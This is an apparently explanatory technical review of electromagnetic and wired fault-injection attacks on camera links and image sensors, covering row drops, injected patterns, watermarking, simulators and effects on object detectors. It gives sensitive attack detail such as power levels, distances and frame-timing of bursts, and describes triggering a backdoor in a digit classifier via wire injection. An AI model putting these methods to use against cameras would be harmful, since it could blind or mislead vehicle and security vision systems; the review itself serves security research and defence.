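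If a frame loses its frame-end packet as well as some rows, the next frame can fill the gap, because the receiver does not detect the end of the first frame and keeps writing rows into the same buffer. According to Jiang and colleagues, a frame that has lost 40 rows and its end packet finishes with 40 rows from the next frame. If the frame-start packet is lost instead, the receiver may not store that frame's data at all.

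Random bit errors would rarely destroy a frame-end packet. At the error rate used earlier, one wrong bit in 10,000, almost half of all row packets arrive damaged. But a frame-end packet has only 32 bits, and its error-correcting code can repair one of them. The chance of two or more independent errors in the same frame-end packet is about five in a million. Losing the packet would normally take a concentrated burst of errors during its transmission, or interference with the signal that announces it.

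Receivers sometimes miss the end of a frame without any attack. Stevenson's driver sets up a second way to recognise the frame-end packet, which is necessary, according to a comment in the code, "to avoid missing frame ends". This presumably cannot help if interference makes the packet unreadable. Other receivers can detect the problem. *imx mipi csis*, a Linux driver for NXP chips, defines separate error flags for a lost frame start and a lost frame end, and Microchip's *Error Detection* describes a receiver that checks whether frame starts and frame ends match.

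Longer bursts make the mixing more obvious. When Jiang and colleagues tripled the length of a burst, more of the object disappeared at the join, and changing when the burst began removed a different part of it. Mixing can also change how many people a face detector finds. In one of their scenes, the count fell from seven to one. In another, it rose from two to nine in one attacked frame and to twelve in a different one.

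### What a receiver that keeps damaged rows would show

The stripes and mixed frames occur because the receiver discards damaged rows and closes the gaps. If it instead kept each damaged row in its proper place, errors included, the rows below would not move. The image would have no colour stripes or leftover rows at the bottom, and the errors would appear as scattered pixels with wrong values.

Discarding damaged rows loses far more of the image than keeping them. With one wrong bit in 10,000, a 640-by-480 frame has about 307 wrong bits, which affect about one pixel in a thousand. Each changes its pixel's value by between 1 and 512, depending on which of the ten bits is wrong. Demosaicing then spreads the larger errors to neighbouring pixels, producing small coloured dots. A receiver that discards every damaged row would instead lose about 228 of the 480 rows to the same 307 errors, assuming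 the errors occur independently.

Texas Instruments (2024) describes a mode for a family of vision processors, some of them for vehicles, in which the receiver continues with the frame after a checksum error in the pixel data. The checksum comes at the end of the packet, so a receiver that forwards pixels as they arrive has already passed on most of the row before it can detect the error.

Keeping damaged rows does not help with every kind of error. If interference adds or removes a pulse on the clock wires, all the later bits in the row can shift, making the rest of the row meaningless. If the receiver misses the start of a packet, it has no row to keep. The header contains the type and length of the data, so in the mode just described, a header error that the receiver cannot correct makes it lose its place in the data and abandon the frame.

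The default setting is stricter. According to Texas Instruments, it makes the receiver stop both the frame and the stream after a checksum error or an uncorrectable header error. In *MIPI acquisition dropping frames*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user connecting a new camera to a Jetson board describes a similar outcome. The logs reported short and discarded frames, and the user was still looking for the cause. On systems like these, an attack would probably produce missing pictures instead of striped ones. A model cannot misread a missing picture, but a single wrong bit would be enough to interrupt the camera.

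Zhang and colleagues, in their work on optically black pixels, found both stripes and dots in attacked images from a Raspberry Pi. They attribute the stripes to lost rows and the dots to altered pixel values. But if the Pi discards every row that fails its checksum, wrong bits on the link should produce few dots, because a 16-bit checksum misses only about one in 65,536 randomly garbled rows. Even if interference garbled every row of a 480-row video at 30 frames per second, only one bad row would get through every four or five seconds. Most of the dots therefore probably come from interference that changed the pixel values before the sensor calculated the checksum.

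## Interference that alters pixel values before they are sent

An image sensor calculates each row's checksum after its converter has turned the pixel voltages into numbers. If interference changes the voltages before conversion, the sensor sends the wrong numbers with a matching checksum. Suppose a pixel should read 400 on a ten-bit scale and interference adds the equivalent of 60. The sensor sends 460, and the receiver also uses 460 to calculate its checksum, so the two checksums agree.

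Corrupting a sensor's analogue readout takes much less voltage than the 130 mV that makes a typical bit on the link uncertain. A ten-bit converter with a one-volt range has steps of about 1 mV, so a few millivolts of noise change the pixel value. However, the wires inside a sensor are far shorter than the cable and pick up less energy.

Unlike a row drop, this interference leaves every row in place, so the image has no hard-edged colour stripes. It adds to the scene or subtracts from it, and the original usually remains visible. The receiver logs no errors and counts the right number of rows. Even a cryptographic signature would be valid if the sensor calculated it from the altered values. Detecting the change requires examining the values themselves, for example by monitoring the covered pixels for abnormal readings.

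### One pixel at a time or one row at a time

How precisely an attacker can alter the picture depends on the order in which the sensor measures its pixels. A CCD of 1,280 by 960 pixels that delivers 30 frames per second passes all its pixels through a single converter, one every 27 nanoseconds. Interference that lasts 27 nanoseconds can therefore brighten one pixel without affecting its neighbours, and a signal that varies from one pixel to the next can draw a picture.

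A CMOS sensor typically has one converter per column and measures a whole row at once, in this example every 35 microseconds. Interference that reaches all the converters equally shifts all 1,280 pixels in the row by about the same amount, so an attacker can produce horizontal bands but not a letter or a face.

Köhler and colleagues give two more reasons why CCDs are vulnerable. The charge travels a long way across the chip before the sensor measures it, and the amplifier comes at the end of that path. They write the brightness Y of a pixel as

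Y = α(C_l + C_m)

where C_l is the charge from light, C_m the charge that the attacker adds, and α the amplification. A camera that raises α in poor light amplifies the attack as well.

Radio interference usually oscillates much faster than a camera takes its measurements. The measured values then trace out a slower wave, an effect called aliasing, which also makes a car's wheels appear to turn slowly on film. If the interference has frequency f and the camera takes f_s measurements per second, the apparent frequency is

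f_alias = |f − N · f_s|

where N is the whole number that makes the result smallest. With 1,000 measurements per second, a wave of 1,010 cycles per second looks like one of 10. A fast radio wave can therefore appear in a picture as a few broad bands. In a CCD, f_s is the number of pixels measured per second, and in a CMOS sensor it is the number of rows.

### Pictures injected into CCD cameras

Köhler and colleagues tested two CCD cameras in a shielded box, transmitting at no more than 100 milliwatts. They made their research group's logo appear in an otherwise black picture from 3 centimetres away, clearly enough for Google's image-recognition service to read the logo's text. At this power, the effect disappeared beyond about 50 centimetres.

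They also aimed random noise at a camera that was reading two barcodes. For each combination of exposure and amplification, they recorded 500 frames with the transmitter off and 500 with it on. With the transmitter off, the software found the barcodes in more than 99 per cent of frames in good settings. Under attack, the rate fell to as low as 1 per cent, although the noise was barely visible. Longer exposures made the attack less effective, probably because they increased the contrast between the bars and the background.

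In this work, the attacker could only brighten pixels and could not choose colours. *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removed both limits. An aliased wave has negative half-cycles as well as positive ones, so it can also subtract from the signal. In one test, the researchers darkened letters to an average brightness of 120 out of 255, against a background of 181. They controlled colour through the Bayer pattern. Giving neighbouring pixels in a red-and-green row the same shift makes the picture lighter or darker, while giving them opposite shifts changes the area's colour, because red rises as green falls.

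They found bands in all 15 commercial CCD cameras they tested, each in its original metal case. They could produce every hue on all 15, but they list a usable frequency range for greyscale patterns on only ten. The interference could brighten pixels by 114 to 156 levels on the nine analogue surveillance cameras, but by only 41 to 103 on the six digital cameras. A pattern cannot brighten a pixel already at its maximum or darken one at zero, so the scene limits what an attacker can add.

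Ren and colleagues then tried to mislead vision systems by adding false content or by hiding real content under bands:

| Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detection | Two models, two datasets, 100 fire and 100 non-fire images from each | Accuracy fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.15–0.21 |
| Cancer diagnosis | 100 positive and 100 negative tissue samples | Accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.40 |
| Night-time object detection | Cars and people injected into 60 dark scenes, three models | Models detected 97 to 100 per cent of the injected objects |
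| QR codes | More than ten scanning systems | All decoded the injected codes |

Half of the fire-detection images contained fire, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy near 0.2 means the injected content determined the model's answer in most cases. The cancer result is weaker evidence because the model was not much better than guessing before the attack.

The falsified images can also fool people. In one study, 40 participants correctly classified 58 per cent of images as real or falsified, and they missed 85 per cent of the falsified cell images. The researchers had matched each pattern to its background to give the attack the best chance of success.

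All four computer-vision tests used the same analogue camera, attacked from 7 centimetres away. Its brightness could be changed over a wider range than that of any other camera in the study, although Ren and colleagues call it representative. The most resistant digital camera allowed about a quarter as much change, so these success rates probably overstate the danger to such cameras. With a directional antenna, the attack worked from up to 1 metre away.

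In their 2025 study of rainbow artefacts, Zhang and colleagues count a third work, *MagShadow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), among the attacks that can place chosen patterns in CCD images.

### Rainbow bands in a CMOS camera

For several years, CMOS sensors appeared not to have this problem. Köhler and colleagues exposed a CMOS webcam and a CMOS surveillance camera to the same transmitter from 3 centimetres away, but could not alter either picture. They attributed the difference to sensor architecture. Ren and colleagues also reported no similar effect on CMOS cameras.

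The rainbow study altered images from the OV5647, a common five-megapixel CMOS sensor. An antenna fed by a 3-watt amplifier sat about 5 centimetres from the cable connecting the sensor to a Raspberry Pi 4B. The strength of the radio wave varied in a regular rhythm, tens of thousands of times per second. At certain settings, translucent red, green and blue bands appeared across the picture of a street scene. The study used 30 times the power that Köhler and colleagues had used, and its cable was exposed instead of inside a finished product. The negative result from Köhler and colleagues may therefore reflect a weak field at the sensor more than any immunity of CMOS.

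Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on object detection by photographing 93 street scenes on a 4K screen, with and without the attack. They labelled people, cars, motorcycles, buses, trucks and traffic lights by hand, then ran six detectors. Four were small versions of YOLO, which finds and labels objects in a single pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

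| Detector | Recall, before → under attack | mAP50 | mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 → 0.513 | 0.775 → 0.632 | 0.606 → 0.470 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.750 → 0.555 | 0.797 → 0.684 | 0.698 → 0.540 |
| YOLOv10 | 0.774 → 0.607 | 0.820 → 0.672 | 0.651 → 0.521 |
| YOLO11 | 0.709 → 0.550 | 0.774 → 0.647 | 0.618 → 0.509 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.742 → 0.735 | 0.832 → 0.793 | 0.608 → 0.544 |
| DETR | 0.745 → 0.702 | 0.724 → 0.657 | 0.430 → 0.377 |

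The YOLO models lost between 14 and 18 per cent of their mAP50, DETR lost 9 per cent and Faster R-CNN lost 5 per cent. Faster R-CNN lost about 11 per cent of its mAP50:95, a stricter measure. It still detected nearly all the objects it had detected before, but its bounding boxes were less accurate.

Faster R-CNN and DETR are much larger than the YOLO versions in the test, and size alone could explain why the bands affected them less. The result therefore does not show that their designs are more resistant. Their recall figures are also not directly comparable with YOLO's. DETR had a precision of only 0.307 without any attack, so more than two-thirds of its detections were false alarms. This suggests that the researchers counted detections in which the model had little confidence. If the bands make the model less certain of an object, that detection can still count under such a low threshold.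 The study gives no error margins, and with 93 scenes the small loss for Faster R-CNN could partly be chance.

Zhang and colleagues infer the analogue cause from how the images look. Purple stripes appear only when packets are lost, and the rainbow images showed no sign of packet loss, so they consider it highly likely that the signal acts directly on the sensor's pixels. They do not report packet counts or checksum errors, and leave the physical mechanism to future work.

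A smooth, translucent band is stronger evidence for their conclusion because it requires thousands of neighbouring pixels to change by similar, moderate amounts. Bit errors on the link would change some pixels by one level and others by hundreds. They would also cause almost every affected row to fail its checksum, and the Raspberry Pi would discard those rows. The values must therefore have changed before the sensor calculated the checksum.

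The evidence from the rainbow study does not show where in the sensor the pixel values changed. The antenna was beside the cable, which carries the sensor's power as well as its data, so the energy may have travelled along the power wires. *CamPI*, a 2026 paper, shows that this route can work. Signals fed directly into a camera's power supply produced controllable bands and disrupted image classifiers. That attack uses a wired connection, however, so it does not prove that a radio signal took the same path in the rainbow study.

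Zhang and colleagues saw fewer, wider bands at higher modulation frequencies. Aliasing could explain this. If a sensor measures 40,000 rows per second, a modulation of 30,000 cycles per second appears as 10,000, and one of 38,000 appears as 2,000. A circuit would also have to separate the modulation from the much faster radio wave that carries it. Circuits that respond unequally to the positive and negative halves of a wave can do this, as Zhang and Rasmussen observed in differential receivers.

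### Watermarks in other people's photographs

In *RF-Eye-D* (2025), Zhuang, Long and Fu use the same kind of bands for defense. The owner of a laboratory or meeting room may want to prove that a leaked photograph was taken there, even if the photographer has removed the location data. A transmitter in the room could mark every picture as the phone takes it, without access to the phone.

The researchers used radio frequencies less than a hundredth of those typically used to attack the link. They held a small magnetic probe close to a phone's CMOS sensor, and bands appeared whose number and colour depended on the frequency. The pattern repeated whenever the frequency rose by a fixed amount, as expected from aliasing in a sensor that measures one row at a time. Their formula also correctly gave 10 and 20 bands in two examples. The row rate in the formula exactly equals the observed repeat interval,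 so they may have derived that rate from the bands. Even so, this is much better evidence for row-by-row analogue corruption than that in the rainbow study.

The transmitter encodes a message by sending a burst for each 1 and nothing for each 0. The phone may start its exposure at any point in the message, so the transmitter repeats the message continuously and begins each repetition with a known sequence. A neural network separates the faint bands from the scene. Zhuang and colleagues trained it entirely on simulated bands added to 10,000 indoor photographs and tested it on 300 real ones.

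With 20 bits per picture, the software misread 7.4 per cent of bits on average. The error rate was 2.5 per cent for white walls and 13.5 per cent for computer screens, whose fine pixel grids also create bands in photographs. The average error rate was 5.1 per cent at 50 bits and 15 per cent at 100 bits. Error correction would leave 32 usable bits out of 50, enough for a room number and a date.

The watermarks can be very faint. In a separate test on a single scene, the average error rate stayed below 10 per cent even when the watermarked picture differed from a clean one by about two levels out of 255. Neither people nor the checks on the link can detect such a change. Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether watermarks this weak affect vision models.

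The method is far from practical in a real room. It worked at up to about 10 centimetres and failed completely when the probe was at 90 degrees to the camera. The researchers calculate that 55 watts and a directional antenna would extend the reach to 1 metre, but this looks optimistic. An antenna as directional as they assume has to be roughly comparable in size to the wavelength, which is 3 kilometres at 100 kilohertz. Even at 40 megahertz, about the highest frequency they consider, the antenna would measure several metres.

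### Where isolated noisy pixels come from

Attacked CMOS pictures sometimes contain isolated bright or coloured dots, which are harder to explain than bands. In their work on covered pixels, Zhang and colleagues first noticed these dots in parts of the picture that should have been dark. They give two accounts of the cause. When describing the attacker, they write that interference corrupts pixel data in the cable, but when explaining why covered pixels react, they point to exposure and readout inside the sensor. The error would occur after the sensor has calculated the checksum in the first account and before it in the second.

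The errors in the dark areas and covered pixels could come from either an added voltage or wrong bits. A dark pixel has a value near zero, so almost any large error of either kind makes it brighter. The values of covered pixels travel in the same packets as the rest of the row, so wrong bits in the cable would change them too.

The shape of the damage suggests that the interference changed bits on the cable. A CMOS sensor measures a whole row together, so analogue interference should produce bands, whereas a wrong bit changes just one pixel. However, the Raspberry Pi discards damaged rows, as explained earlier, which is evidence against the cable. The last row of a frame is probably an exception, because no row follows to overwrite it. Wrong bits on the link could therefore leave dots in a single row near the bottom of the picture, but not all over the picture.

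The cause of dots scattered across the whole picture must therefore be inside the sensor. The converters in different columns are not identical, so strong interference might cause errors in a few while the others keep working. It could also disturb the digital circuits that handle the pixel values after conversion and before the checksum is calculated. The checksum would then still be valid, even though the fault was digital.

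A raw image of a motionless scene could help distinguish these causes. A single wrong bit changes a value by a power of two, so large errors would cluster around 128, 256 and 512. Disturbed voltages would produce a continuous range of errors. A burst that flips several neighbouring bits would make the two causes harder to tell apart. The receiver's checksum result for each row is a more direct test. If a row with dots passed the checksum, its pixel values were almost certainly wrong before they entered the cable.

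## Laboratory benches and simulated attacks

Most researchers who study interference on camera links use the same kind of bench. A monitor displays photographs from a public dataset, and the camera under test films the monitor. A signal generator produces the interference, an amplifier strengthens it, and an antenna or magnetic probe directs it at the camera's cable or casing. A computer saves the camera's images and runs a vision model on them.

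Researchers can display a scene on a monitor and photograph it with the transmitter on and off, so the interference is the only intended difference. But the transmitter could disturb the monitor or the recording equipment. Köhler and colleagues therefore kept the camera and antenna in a shielded box and checked that transmitting had no effect when the camera was off. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, the laptop that displayed the faces was at least 49 centimetres from the transmitter and showed no ill effects.

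| Study | Target | Power | Distance to cable or casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Eight CMOS cameras, five of them sealed products | Not stated at the antenna | Up to 8.2 cm, or over 30 cm with a directional antenna |
| Zhang and colleagues (covered pixels) | Four CMOS sensors on a Raspberry Pi | 1 to 5 W | 5 to 20 cm |
| Zhang and colleagues (simulation) | The same four sensor models | 2 to 3 W | 2 to 20 cm |
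| Zhang and colleagues (rainbow bands) | One CMOS sensor on a Raspberry Pi | 3 W | About 5 cm |
| *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* | One camera module, outdoors | About 3 W | About 2 cm |
| *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* | One sealed phone | 2 W | 0 to 3 cm |
| Köhler and colleagues | Two CCD cameras | At most 0.1 W | 3 to 50 cm |

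The power figures are hard to compare because they describe the amplifier, not the field at the cable. An antenna much shorter than the wavelength radiates only part of the power it receives. Jiang and colleagues give the power at the signal generator, about a third of a milliwatt in most tests, but not how much the amplifier added. Even a stated setting can be unreliable. In the study of covered pixels, the disturbance dropped suddenly at 3.5 watts and rose again at 5 watts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their amplifier was unstable at 3.5 watts.

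The facial-recognition study is the only one in the table that reports field strength. At the centre of the transmitting loop, the researchers measured about 192 volts per metre and 175 milligauss (17.5 microtesla). In a radio wave far from its source, a magnetic field that strong would come with an electric field of about 5,250 volts per metre, 27 times what they measured. If their meters were accurate at this frequency, the phone was in a near field dominated by its magnetic component.

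### Eight cameras and one car

Jiang and colleagues tested three development boards with exposed camera cables and five sealed consumer products. The boards' cameras failed at distances of up to 78 to 82 millimetres. The sealed products had a shorter reach:

| Sealed product | Longest reach |
|---|---|
| Dashboard camera | 75 mm |
| Another dashboard camera | 40 mm |
| Home security camera | 32 mm |
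| Phone | 18 mm |
| Door-access terminal | 15 mm |

The sealed products average 36 millimetres, less than half the average for the boards. Finished products therefore seem harder to disturb, but it is not clear why. They differ from development boards in casing, cable length and circuit layout, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences. One of the dashboard cameras was almost as easy to disturb as an open board.

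On the Raspberry Pi, the interference needed more power at greater distances, but with enough power it visibly damaged more than 95 per cent of the pictures at every distance up to 8 centimetres. This figure does not measure how often a model then made a mistake.

In the study of covered pixels, Zhang and colleagues varied one condition at a time from a default of 3 watts at 5 centimetres. They saw stripes at all frequencies between 25 and 100 MHz, but none at 20 centimetres. In the simulation study, however, attacks by some of the same researchers removed rows at 20 centimetres, with one of the same sensor models and the same nominal power. The limit evidently depends on details of the set-up, so 20 centimetres is not a safe distance.

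The facial-recognition study tested one phone without opening it. The interference produced coloured vertical lines that drifted sideways, which the researchers attribute to disturbed pixel timing. The lines may also be the row-by-row bands described earlier, because phone makers usually mount the sensor with its rows running along the length of the phone, which makes the rows vertical in a picture taken with the phone upright. The researchers do not report how the phone was held. They did not tune their signal to any face-recognition model, but they tried many settings and kept one that visibly distorted the picture.

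Jiang and colleagues also carried out one trial in a car. They attached a small battery-powered transmitter to the back of a dashboard camera and ran the resulting pictures through Faster R-CNN. The detector missed cars, reported a person and a train that were not there, and labelled one car as a truck and another as a boat. The paper includes two pictures for each kind of error but not the number of frames recorded or the number that contained errors. The trial shows that the attack can work on a sealed product in a real vehicle. It did not test the attack's range, because the transmitter touched the camera, or its effect on driving systems, because this camera only records.

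### Why timing determines where a stripe falls

A sensor sends its rows from top to bottom, so the moment at which interference arrives determines which row it damages. If a burst begins Δt seconds after the start of a frame, and the camera takes F frames per second, Jiang and colleagues calculate the stripe's starting position, as a fraction of the picture's height, as

position = Δt · F

At 30 frames per second, a burst that begins 10 milliseconds into the frame starts a stripe 30 per cent of the way down, at row 144 of 480. The formula assumes that the sensor sends rows throughout the frame period, but most sensors pause between frames and send the rows faster, so the stripe starts somewhat lower.

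To place a stripe deliberately, an attacker therefore has to know when each frame begins. Jiang and colleagues detected the start of a frame from the cable's faint emissions and sent the burst during the next frame. Their signal generator responded within 100 nanoseconds, a negligible delay given that a row in this example lasts about 69 microseconds.

Even an attacker who knows the frame rate cannot keep a stripe over one object for long without a way to follow the camera's timing, because the transmitter and the camera have separate clocks. If the clocks differ by one part in 10,000, the stripe moves about one and a half rows per second, or 86 rows per minute. The transmitter in the car sent pulses at a set interval, and the paper describes no receiver in it, so its stripes probably fell at uncontrolled heights.

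Most of the other benches do not try to control where the stripes appear. In the study of covered pixels, the default signal lasted for a whole frame, so it could damage rows anywhere in the picture. Such a signal needs no timing, but the number and position of the stripes vary from frame to frame, so a success rate from such a bench is an average over many different patterns of damage.

### Claims of longer range

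Several papers suggest that an attacker with more power or a better antenna could work from much further away. Zhang and colleagues write that doubling the distance takes roughly four times the power. They cite an earlier attack that interrupted electric vehicle charging from 10 metres away, but charging cables are several metres long and pick up far more energy than a camera's ribbon cable.

Köhler and colleagues estimate range with the Friis equation, which gives the power P_r that one antenna receives from another:

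P_r / P_t = G_t · G_r · (λ / 4πd)²

Here P_t is the transmitted power, λ the wavelength and d the distance. G_t and G_r are the gains of the transmitting and receiving antennas in each other's direction, and equal 1 for an antenna that works equally well in every direction. The equation holds only in the far field. At 85 MHz and 5 centimetres, with both gains at 1, it predicts that the receiving antenna collects 31 times the transmitted power, which is impossible. At 20 centimetres, the longest distance in the study of covered pixels, it still predicts almost twice the transmitted power.

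Rough estimates of the power needed for a longer-range attack depend heavily on how the field is assumed to weaken with distance. Suppose 3 watts at 85 MHz is just enough to cause stripes at 15 centimetres. By the inverse-square law, an attack from 1 metre would need about 130 watts. If the field instead falls with the cube of the distance until the near field ends, at 56 centimetres, the attack would need about 26 kilowatts. The true figure probably lies between the two, because the cube law assumes an antenna much smaller than 15 centimetres. But the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200, so the bench results cannot show whether an attack from 1 metre is practical.

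The inverse-square law works better at higher frequencies. Near 1 gigahertz, the top of the range that Jiang and colleagues tested, the near field of a small antenna ends at about 5 centimetres, so their result of over 30 centimetres with a directional antenna may be a far-field measurement. However, they do not state the power or frequency for that test, so it cannot be used to estimate longer ranges.

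Moving an antenna can also change its angle to the camera, which is how Köhler and colleagues explained finding more noise at 20 centimetres than at 10. With only four distances, one such change can distort the whole trend. A convincing test of range would measure the field at the camera as well as the distance, and would extend to several metres.

### What the benches leave out

Mixed frames do much less damage when the camera films a photograph on a monitor, because the image does not move. Jiang and colleagues also kept the bursts short in their main tests to avoid visible mixing. Their success rates therefore mainly measure the effect of coloured stripes, and the same interference might do more harm in moving traffic.

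Monitors also cannot reproduce the brightness of headlights or low sun, so the camera needs to adjust its exposure less. Jiang and colleagues found that these adjustments change the colours of an attacked picture, and that their detector was sensitive to the difference. Results from a steadily lit screen may not hold at dusk or at the entrance to a tunnel.

*Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* addressed some of these problems with outdoor tests. The researchers set up their equipment on a bridge over a road where gates slowed the traffic. They took 94 pairs of photographs, one with interference and one without, as close together as possible. At least three people labelled the objects, and the majority decided. The researchers labelled 85 pairs from the *GlitchHiker* monitor tests in the same way and ran the same detectors on both sets. The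 attack impaired some detectors more on the outdoor pictures and others more on the monitor pictures. The two sets also differ in camera angle and object size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the monitor.

Even outdoors, the probe was about 2 centimetres from the cable. An exposed ribbon cable is an easy target. In a finished product, the cable is usually shorter and may run close to a metal frame or a grounded layer of the circuit board, either of which reduces the interference it picks up. None of the sealed products tested was a camera that helps steer a vehicle.

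Tests on development boards also leave out differences between receivers. Zhang and colleagues connected all their sensors to a Raspberry Pi, so their results do not show how many other receivers would lose images entirely instead of delivering striped ones.

Very strong interference can also stop a camera instead of altering its pictures. In tests on CCD cameras, Ren and colleagues saw overexposed pictures and communication errors when the signal was too strong, and Zhang and colleagues warn that excessive power could damage the circuit. Jiang and colleagues calculate their success rates from the pictures they collected and do not report how often a camera froze or failed to deliver a frame. In a car or a security system, such a failure might trigger a warning long before a striped picture did.

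### Wires attached to the link

A direct connection to the link gives an attacker much finer control. In *Experimental Study of Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2022) connected two signal drivers to the data wires between a sensor and a Raspberry Pi 4. The drivers' signals cancelled each other for most of the picture, leaving the data unchanged. At a chosen moment they stopped cancelling, which altered the pixels in one small part.

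They used this to trigger a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten digits. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds pictures with a small mark and a false label to the training data. The model learns to give the false label whenever the mark appears, and otherwise works normally. The mark has to appear in almost exactly the same place as in training. This is difficult if the mark is part of the scene, because any movement of the camera or the object shifts it.

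A mark injected on the wires triggered the backdoor in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for conventional tampering with the input image. The injected mark worked more often because it stays in the same place in the picture, while conventional tampering positions the mark less steadily. This result does not show that radio interference could do the same, since a radio signal reaches all the wires at once and the attacker cannot easily limit it to a few pixels.

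The mark reached the model in this experiment, so the Raspberry Pi must have accepted rows whose pixels had changed in transit. Either the altered rows still had valid checksums, or the receiver kept rows that failed the check. The second explanation would conflict with what Jiang and colleagues learned about an earlier Raspberry Pi. The receiver's error count during such an attack would show which explanation is right.

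*Adversarial Examples Created by Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface* (Oyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that did not need a backdoor. The researchers calculated in advance which small changes to the picture would make an ordinary traffic-sign model misread a particular sign as another of their choice. In simulation, changing 5.2 to 5.5 per cent of the picture was enough. They then injected the changes on the wires, and the model on the Raspberry Pi misread the sign. A more robust version also worked when the sign's position and size in the picture varied slightly.

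The wired experiments are invasive, but they are useful for judging defences because they show what an attacker with precise control over the link could do to a model.

### Simulating an attack by deleting rows

Collecting attacked pictures is slow, and few laboratories have the equipment. If lost rows cause most of the damage, software can produce similar pictures by deleting rows from undamaged ones. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues developed works in four steps:

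1. Sort the numbers of the rows to delete from highest to lowest.
2. Delete these rows from the raw picture, one at a time.
3. Add the same number of rows at the bottom to restore the original height, for example by copying rows from the top.
4. Demosaic the result as usual.

The order in the first step matters because each deletion moves the rows below it up by one. To delete rows 1 and 4, the program removes row 4 first. If it removed row 1 first, the original row 5 would move into position 4, and the program would delete it instead of the original row 4.

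Most public datasets contain only finished colour pictures, so Zhang and colleagues first use existing software to estimate the raw pictures. They also move and shorten the labelled box around each object to allow for the missing rows.

The simulator takes 0.49 seconds per picture on a laptop processor, compared with 96 seconds on the bench, where someone had to adjust the signal before each photograph. Much of the difference comes from this manual work, so an automated bench could narrow it considerably. The simulator's more lasting advantage is that it needs no transmitter or shielded room.

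### How closely the simulation matches

To check the simulator, Zhang and colleagues displayed 100 photographs on a monitor and recorded each with and without interference. They adjusted the attack to produce an average of 3, 6 or 15 stripes. They then inferred which rows were lost, as described earlier, and deleted the same rows from the undamaged pictures.

They measured how well the result matched the real attacked picture with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches x and y from the same place in two pictures:

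SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

The μ terms are the average brightness of each patch, σₓ² and σᵧ² measure how much the brightness varies within each patch, and σₓᵧ measures how much the two patches vary together. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by values near zero. The whole picture's score is the average over all patches, and identical pictures score 1.

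| Comparison | Raw picture | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two undisturbed pictures | about 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Real attack and simulation | about 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Real attack and random row deletion | about 0.5 | 0.67 |

The raw pictures match closely, but the match weakens after reconstruction, when the simulation scores only about two-thirds of the way from random deletion to the best possible score. The researchers reconstructed both pictures with the same demosaicing method, so differences between cameras' processors cannot explain the gap. Small errors in locating the lost rows probably contribute, because demosaicing turns a single misplaced row into a coloured line. Altered pixels that the simulator does not model may also contribute.

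The simulated pictures' average similarity to the raw attacked pictures stayed between 0.84 and 0.96 when the researchers changed the frequency, power, distance, angle or sensor. But the researchers note that the simulator cannot predict which rows a given transmitter will destroy. When they later used it to test vision models, they placed between 1 and 20 stripes at random.

The simulator also leaves out losses of adjacent rows, although a long burst of real interference can destroy many rows together. The simulated attack is therefore fairly mild. Twenty stripes require only 40 lost rows, about 2 per cent of a 1,944-row picture.

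### Does "statistically indistinguishable" mean the same?

Zhang and colleagues call their synthetic pictures "statistically indistinguishable" from real ones. For vision models, the claim rests on 18 statistical tests. They ran about 11 object detectors and a similar number of segmentation models on both kinds of picture, and calculated three versions of mAP for 3, 6 and 15 stripes. For each combination of model type, mAP version and stripe count, they compared the real and synthetic scores with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one group tends to rank higher when all the scores are ranked together.

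The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. Here the p-values ranged from 0.094 to 0.767, so none of the tests found a difference. But a test can miss a real difference if there is too little data or too much variation.

Both problems apply here. The scores vary widely because some models are much better than others. If their standard deviation were 0.10, a test with 11 scores in each group would detect a true difference in mAP of about 0.13 four times out of five, and smaller differences less often. An error of that size would matter to anyone using the simulator to compare models.

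The test also treats the two groups of scores as independent, although the same models produced both. Suppose all 11 detectors scored exactly 0.01 higher on synthetic pictures than on real ones. The Mann-Whitney test would probably show no significant difference, because 0.01 is small compared with the differences between detectors. A paired test, which compares each detector's two scores, would give a p-value of about 0.001.

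The p-values suggest a small but consistent difference between the two kinds of picture. If both had the same effect, the p-values would be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and about four of the 18 would be below 0.2. Instead, 13 are below 0.2 and only one is above 0.5. The tests are not independent, since they use the same models and closely related scores, so a single chance difference could have affected many of them. The pattern therefore does not prove a mismatch, but it does not support a claim of equivalence either.

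To show equivalence, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, such as 0.02 in mAP, and then show that the likely range of the true difference lies within that limit. Their existing scores may be enough for this if they compare each model with itself.

### Simulators that choose the damage

Other researchers use simulation to search for the most harmful pattern. Jiang and colleagues looked for stripes that would make a detector lose a particular truck, report a person who was not there, or mistake a traffic light for a stop sign. They then reproduced the patterns on a real camera, and the detector made the same mistakes. They show one example of each but do not say how many attempts failed. They also had access to the camera's pictures while preparing the attack, which the attacker they usually assume would not have.

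*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) applies the idea to systems that track objects through video. In its simulator, an optimisation program adjusts the position and width of a fixed number of stripes. A stripe's position represents the timing of the interference, and its width the duration. Treating width as duration does not fit the row-drop mechanism, in which a stripe's width depends on the time between two separate losses. Interference that lasted as long as the stripe would destroy those rows instead of changing their colour. The model better fits interference that alters pixel values before the sensor sends them, which the study also includes among its targets.

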